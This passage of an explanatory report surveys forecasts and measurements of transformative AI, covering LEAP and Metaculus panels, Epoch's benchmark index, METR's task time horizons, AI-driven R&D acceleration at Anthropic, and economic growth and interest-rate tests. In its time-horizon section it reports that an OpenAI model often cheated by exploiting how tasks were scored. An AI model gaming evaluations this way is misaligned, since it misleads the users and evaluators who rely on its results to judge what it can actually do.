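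These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree AGI exists before 2100. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.8 gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall 50% date falls around 2057 or 2058. These figures are approximate, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of 103 researchers in an October 2026 poll said AGI is already here. The poll used a looser definition of AGI: a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

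LEAP has used the panel's own opinion to settle questions, which has caused confusion. Its first report gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario as the closest match. A forecaster could answer 23% because they were certain that opinion would split 23 to 77, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose "rapid". According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, helped to identify the error.

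Another LEAP question comes closer to Karnofsky's rough definition. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would reach level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least comparable to agriculture's, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The questions use different kinds of average, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many experts think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's demanding definition of AGI.

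### Metaculus

Metaculus, also a Coefficient grantee, lets anyone enter a forecast and revise it later. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date of a single system that can do four things:

- It can hold a text conversation well enough to pass a version of the Turing test.
- It can answer at least 90% of a set of language puzzles that require common sense.
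- It can score at or above the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test.
- It can learn to explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that one exists. In a disputed case, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses decide by majority vote.

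A system could pass all four tests without doing anyone's job or speeding up science, so "weakly general AI" is not the same as transformative AI. A transformative system could also exist while the forecasting question remained unresolved, if nobody had tested the system on the game.

At the end of December 2024, the median forecast was 14 October 2026. By July 2025, Metaculus showed 2 May 2027, and its list of AGI questions in July 2026 showed 23 August 2028. AI improved greatly over those 19 months, but the forecast date stayed about two years away. This is probably partly because forecasters had to rule out dates that had already passed. They may also have started to doubt that anyone would run the required tests.

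Metaculus also has a question about a harder milestone, the "first general AI system", which must pass a longer conversation test, do well on exams, write programs and assemble a model car. The median forecast was June 2033 when Berger and Oehlsen cited it in 2025, September 2032 when Longterm Wiki recorded it in March 2026, and October 2032 in Metaculus's July list. Forecasters had moved this date slightly closer while pushing back the date for the easier system.

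### How forecasts compare with outcomes

Many recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low. The table's first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the others come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd is a LEAP panellist and includes his own forecasts in the comparison.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
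| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
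| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error may be that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024, whose median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. In September 2026, the month their answers were published, OpenAI announced a solution to such a problem, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. In 2025, the experts on LEAP disagreed sharply about whether AI would solve one by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave an 81% chance, while another quarter gave 30%.

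Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that specialists did better, and that leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if those leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. He also estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, though Anthropic's revenue has been well above the scenario's figure for the largest AI company.

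These misses are correlated, because the same improvements in AI models raise scores in mathematics and programming and help companies sell more. They also cover only about 18 months of unusually fast progress. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Their record is therefore a reason to expect new abilities sooner than the median forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect economic transformation earlier by the same amount.

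### What planners can use

Forecasters can learn from short-range questions because they soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has had such feedback on a 25-year forecast about AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and their recent results suggest that their skill doesn't transfer fully to AI. A government can still learn something when the same panel changes its answers to the same question. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters answered LEAP's question about AI's effect on society twice, nine months apart, and the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters.

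Some decisions don't require a precise date for transformative AI. The funder in the earlier example values a finished training programme at 1.5 times a finished evaluation project. On the same assumptions, the programme is the better choice if the chance of transformative AI within ten years is below about 40%.

Suppose the funder uses AI Impacts' milestones as a stand-in for transformative AI and counts from 2026. A 50% chance by 2098 implies a 9% chance within ten years, and a 50% chance by 2042 implies about 35%. The programme is better in both cases, so the 56-year difference between the two wordings doesn't affect this choice. But if the 50% date were 2039 instead of 2042, the ten-year chance would be about 41% and the evaluation project would be better. Given the recent underestimates, the funder should take a three-year error seriously.

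## Independent measurement: Epoch AI and METR

Epoch AI and METR are non-profit research groups that measure the AI that companies have already built, whereas survey researchers and forecasting panels collect opinions about what AI will do. Many forecasters start from the two groups' figures. Epoch, a Coefficient Giving grantee, mainly records what goes into AI models and how they score on standard tests. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have already been timed doing. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to models and tokens, the units of text that companies use to charge for their models.

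### What Epoch records

Most leading AI companies no longer publish how much computation they use to train their best models, so Epoch estimates it. Training an ordinary language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token the model learns from. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a company keeps its parameter and token counts secret, Epoch can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and the share of the chips' capacity that the run used. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that matters little for a trend in which compute grows several-fold every year.

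Epoch also tracks data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements, and estimates their power capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. It collects data on the prices of chips and of using models. A 2025 Epoch analysis found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. A planner can therefore expect a new ability to become much cheaper after it appears, but can't say how quickly.

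John Crox used Epoch's records to find out which inputs to the Bio Anchors forecast were wrong. Epoch has to look at test results to see what capabilities this computing power produces.

### Many tests on one scale

A benchmark is useful for only a few years, after models begin to solve some of it and before every good model gets nearly full marks. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks on a single scale, so people can compare models from periods when different benchmarks were useful.

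The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, along with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The three are related by a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 145 should score 50%, a model at 155 should score 88%, and one at 165 should score 98%. The first ten points of extra capability add 38 percentage points to the score and the next ten add only 10, which is why a benchmark stops being informative near the top.

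A model gets a high value if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because each rating depends on the other, a computer finds the set of values that best fits all the scores at once. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

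On this scale, the best model's score rose from about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that the rate of improvement almost doubled in the spring of 2024. Progress has been fairly steady since September 2024, at about 14 points a year by Epoch's estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the same method to detect a sudden acceleration, for instance if AI began to automate AI research. This requires more of the index than ranking models does. A ranking requires only that a higher value means a better model, but a claim that progress has doubled in speed also assumes that the step from 150 to 155 is as large as the step from 130 to 135. The test scores don't guarantee that. Some tests are also trivial for people and hard for machines, so one number can't describe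 the abilities of both very well.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch makes benchmarks as well as collecting scores. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

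In January 2025 it emerged that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them as a check.

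When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The December result came from a different version of the model with more computing time, on a somewhat different set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. But the company being tested had paid for the test, could see most of the answers and announced the first striking result. Withholding 50 of the solutions was a sensible remedy, since a model that had memorised answers should do noticeably worse on those problems than on the rest.

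### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI in units that need less explanation. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group arrives at this figure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
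2. It connects a model to software tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the results. On this curve, the log-odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), fall by the same amount each time the task doubles in length.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39, so the four-hour task length has to be halved about 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 times. That makes the 80% horizon about 48 minutes. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is little more than a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, but the example shows that a model with a four-hour 50% horizon may be reliable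 only on much shorter tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The later measurements in the table come from METR's second, larger set of tasks.

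| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026. That March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. The trend barely changed. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, and a dashboard by Dror Poleg that uses METR's later results gives 129 days. A 20% error is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at that rate. METR's choice of tasks made a larger difference. With the original set, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.3 hours.

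### Where the scale runs out

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and a model that completes nearly every task produces few failures. The 50% point then depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Human times for such tasks are also expensive to collect, since they require days of paid work by a specialist.

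The effect became obvious in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting the way a task was scored. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours under a more lenient scoring rule. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR considered neither figure robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a user who wants the work done, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating.

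William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies a subtler problem at the lower end of the scale. It reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose about as METR assumes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons rose through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress in those two years was less impressive than the doublings suggest. The rapid gains since then are harder to attribute to this effect.

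METR published new tests on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also adds tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

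### What companies report about themselves

Trackers most want to measure AI's contribution to AI research, because Davidson's feedback begins when AI speeds up that research. Companies have the best data. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development (R&D) under human supervision as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

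OpenAI's detailed figures are more modest than that phrase suggests. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that by October OpenAI's agents could complete on their own 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If they meant this literally, a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them. That would be a large gain, but OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

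Opinions like these are weak evidence. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

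### Inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR sought better evidence by examining Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR was very unsure of that share. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its former rate.

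The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

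The two numbers are compatible, however. If AI made staff 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish everything in about half the time. In a discussion of a model by METR's Thomas Kwa, a commenter points out that if coding takes half of researchers' time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, no increase in coding speed can more than double their output.

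There are several reasons to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The doubling also depends on the assumption that points on the scale are equally large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that much of the acceleration visible in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. That doesn't necessarily contradict METR, since a company can buy more experiments and hire more researchers without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

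Epoch's index for the whole frontier shows no comparable change since late 2024. This may be partly because Epoch can test only the models it can access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Independent trackers who rely on public releases could therefore detect the start of a feedback loop months late.

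METR had access to more evidence, but few people can check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but it would apply to almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research.

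A company's public wording can also hide how close it is to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Others learned how narrow the margin was only because of an outside reader.

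### Tidy tests and untidy work

Naam mainly objects that test results greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time, is about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. Estimates for newer models, extrapolated from Epoch's index, are 33 times his OpenAI figure and 41 times his Google figure. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend.

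OpenAI's published success rates suggest that the answer depends on the reliability required. The lower half of this table comes from drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
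| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation is crude because it fits a curve through two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Even so, it suggests that Naam and METR could both be largely right. At 50% reliability, the horizon on real work is growing almost as fast as on METR's tests, though from a much lower level. At 80% it has hardly changed, perhaps because agents fail some real tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of their progress.

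METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people timed for the human baseline had no background knowledge of the tasks, so an employee who knows the project might do the same job several times faster. METR has also found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. It therefore warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the chart for often implying that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

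OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids automatic marking, called perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity has no pass mark and is hard to saturate, but it is an even weaker guide than a benchmark score to how well a model does useful work. The same post describes GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, as more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

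### How far this bears on transformative AI

None of these measures covers enough kinds of work to show that AI has met Karnofsky's jobs clause, and a longer horizon or a higher index value doesn't show that the economy has changed. The results give anyone who expects AI to transform the world through millions of ordinary workplaces a reason to study those workplaces more closely, but they help little in predicting when that transformation will happen.

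They matter much more if AI transforms AI research first, because software and machine learning are then the right professions to test. Doubling the pace at one company would also be an effect of AI, not just a capability, though it would fall far short of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. thezvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, less than a year away. According to him, Ajeya Cotra, who made the Bio Anchors forecast and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

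One year of data with a range of 1.3 to 3 can't support such a precise date. If the pace doubled and then stayed constant, four years of progress would take two. To get much faster than that, AI would have to keep speeding up research as the easy parts ran out. It would also have to speed up the choice of what to work on, and models were weak at this in METR's newest tests. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so a government that wanted to act on the warning would have to trust METR or demand the same access.

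## How economists would detect a transformation

Epoch and METR measure AI systems, which can improve on those measures for years before the economy changes. Economists who want to detect transformative AI look instead at output, wages, investment and interest rates. They first have to express Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution as a number, and most use the economy's growth rate.

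### How fast is transformative?

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Tom Davidson, who later modelled how AI could speed up AI research, calls growth "explosive" if it exceeds 30% a year. The time an economy takes to double is

years to double = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| Yearly growth | Years to double | Significance |
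|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | Roughly the world average since 1900 |
| 20% | 3.8 | The economist William Nordhaus's threshold for a "Singularity" |
| 30% | 2.6 | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |

The annual rate of economic growth has risen tenfold before. In the estimates Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the ancient figures are very uncertain.

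The 30% threshold is stricter than Karnofsky's definition requires. Muehlhauser's figures imply that world output per person rose about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000. If output per person grew by 7% a year, it would rise that much again in just over 50 years. That would surely be comparable to the industrial revolution, but an observer using the 30% threshold would not count it as a transformation.

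Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set a lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025). They define transformative AI as AI that enables a sustained rise in total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In the United States it has recently grown by about 1% a year, so their threshold is roughly 3% to 5% a year.

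### Growth that feeds on itself

Ordinary investment can't produce explosive growth, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. A company gains a lot by giving every employee a laptop, but a second set would add little because nobody would be free to use it. Davidson examined what would happen if machines could also do the employees' work in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

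Suppose robots do every job and each $100 worth of robots produces $40 of output a year. Their owners reinvest half the output in more robots, and 5% of the robots wear out each year. The stock of robots and total output then both grow by 20% − 5% = 15% a year. If better designs raise the $40 to $70, growth rises to 30%. Since the robots also do the research that improves the designs, growth can keep accelerating.

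Davidson thinks something similar happened before about 1880. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. Ideas are especially powerful in this loop because any number of factories can use the same one at once. Then families in rich countries began having fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Growth in output per person in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year since. Robots would restore the loop, because people could use extra output to build more of them.

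He found some historical support in five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. But five is a very small sample, and places that could support more people may have had other advantages, such as better plants to domesticate. A model based on the same loop also predicted slower growth than occurred around the industrial revolution, which suggests that something else changed then too.

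David Roodman's model, which extends the long historical growth curve, puts the first year of explosive growth at 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson rejects this as a default forecast because the model assumes that higher output still leads to more people. Without advanced AI, he expects growth to slow, since ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers can't keep rising quickly if population growth slows.

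Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He estimated a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance of more than a third that it would then cause such growth, and multiplied the two. In a survey he cites, every economist was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The organisers had shown them data only for the twentieth century and hadn't mentioned AI, so the economists' answers are weak evidence about what AI would do if it could replace labour.

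### The bottleneck objection

Many economists doubt that machines will take over every necessary task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2017 model, which Davidson discusses, that one essential task that still needs people can hold back everything else. The remaining task might be caring for the sick, if patients insist on a human carer, or an experiment that takes ten years because the organism it studies takes ten years to grow.

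How much this limits growth depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, machines do 95% of the work at negligible cost, and everyone moves to the other 5%. Output can then rise 20-fold before growth falls back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 11 years. If people still had to do half the work, output could only double, which would take less than three years. A bottleneck can therefore rule out endless explosive growth without ruling out a transformation, though the objection is much stronger when automation leaves half of all work to people.

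Davidson gives less than a 50% chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%. He argues that the rewards for removing bottlenecks would be huge and that a single country could be enough, and he notes that China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018. The Chinese example gives his argument little support, because China was largely adopting technology already developed elsewhere.

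Bottlenecks also make a transformation harder to see. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, expect AI to do best at tasks whose results are easy to measure, so the limits on output may end up wherever AI helps least. They also point out that a firm has to take talented people off current production to redesign its work around AI. Measured productivity could then stall, or even dip, while the most important changes were under way. (One of the three, Aaron Chatterji, also works at OpenAI.)

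Their chapter is in the volume from the Stanford conference on transformative AI, where participants assumed that the technology already exists. The volume and the research agenda therefore need different evidence. A planner can use the chapters to work out what abundant machine intelligence would do to firms, but the chapters do not address how likely that abundance is. The agenda's definition is based on productivity growth, so observers can test it against official statistics. The agenda also lists nine broad research problems, including income distribution, who makes decisions, and the transition, and a single growth figure would not measure any of them.

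### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus looked in American data for early signs of a transformation. His argument depends on how easily firms can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, firms can keep shifting work to the input that is getting cheaper, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually stop speeding up growth.

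In his 2017 draft, Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Little seemed unusual for decades, but after about 70 years growth became extremely rapid. By year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital. He derived several signs of such a future and compared them with data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015.

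| Sign of approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
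| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, but still far from dominant | Weakly positive |
| Hidden computing gains raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods whose productivity was rising fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they had shifted it slightly towards goods with slower productivity growth, which slowed growth by around 0.1% a year.

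Nordhaus estimated when the Singularity would arrive by extending the trends in the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital receives 80% of income. At its recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that the Singularity was not near, but in the published version he presents the tests as a source of early warning.

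The straight-line projection is the weakest part of this, because the process accelerates in his own model. There, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% means multiplying that ratio by six, which requires 6⁵, or 7,776, times as much effective capital per worker. That would take 94 years if effective capital per worker grew by 10% a year, and 13 years if it doubled every year. Most capital is buildings and machinery, which won't double every year, but the computing power that AI runs on has grown faster than that.

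The positive signs also have other possible causes. Nordhaus acknowledged that some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement errors. In 2021, Davidson accepted the negative results as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but not as strong evidence about later decades. The bigger problem now is that the data end years before companies began selling language models, so economists would have to repeat the tests with newer data to get a warning from them.

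### Reading forecasts from interest rates

Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors trade on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more. In a simple version of the theory,

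real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and there is no extinction risk, 2% growth implies a real rate of 3%, and 30% growth implies 31%.

Share prices are harder to interpret. AI might raise profits if it goes well, but extinction would make shares worthless, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits. A rise in an AI company's share price therefore doesn't show that investors expect a transformation.

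To test the theory, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, along with forecasts from 89 countries. On average, real rates rose by about half a point with each one-point rise in expected growth. But the relationship was noisy, and expected growth explained no more than 10% of the movement in rates in any of their comparisons of changes over time. They also calculated that the American ten-year real rate at the end of 2022, 1.6%, implied growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade. They warned against taking that figure too seriously, but it is far below 30%.

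In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

Investors could also give explosive growth a modest chance without moving rates much. Suppose they see a 10% chance of a decade of 30% growth and a 90% chance of a decade of 2% growth. On the same assumptions as before, the ten-year real rate would be just under one percentage point higher than if 2% growth were certain. A 50% chance would raise it by about six points. The test can show that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within ten years, but can hardly distinguish a 10% chance from no chance. Karnofsky thought a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was enough to justify a major programme.

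Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The kind of growth does matter, because someone who expects more of today's goods in 2040 has less reason to save, while one who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale that year has a strong reason to save for it.

### What the bond market has done

Later evidence has made the test harder to use. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. If the simple theory is right, yields should rise when impressive models make investors expect faster growth. Instead, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest when Metaculus forecasters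 moved their predicted date for general AI closer.

Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that an average release either reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Because it seems odd that AI progress would make either extreme less likely, they consider other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save much of their income in safe bonds.

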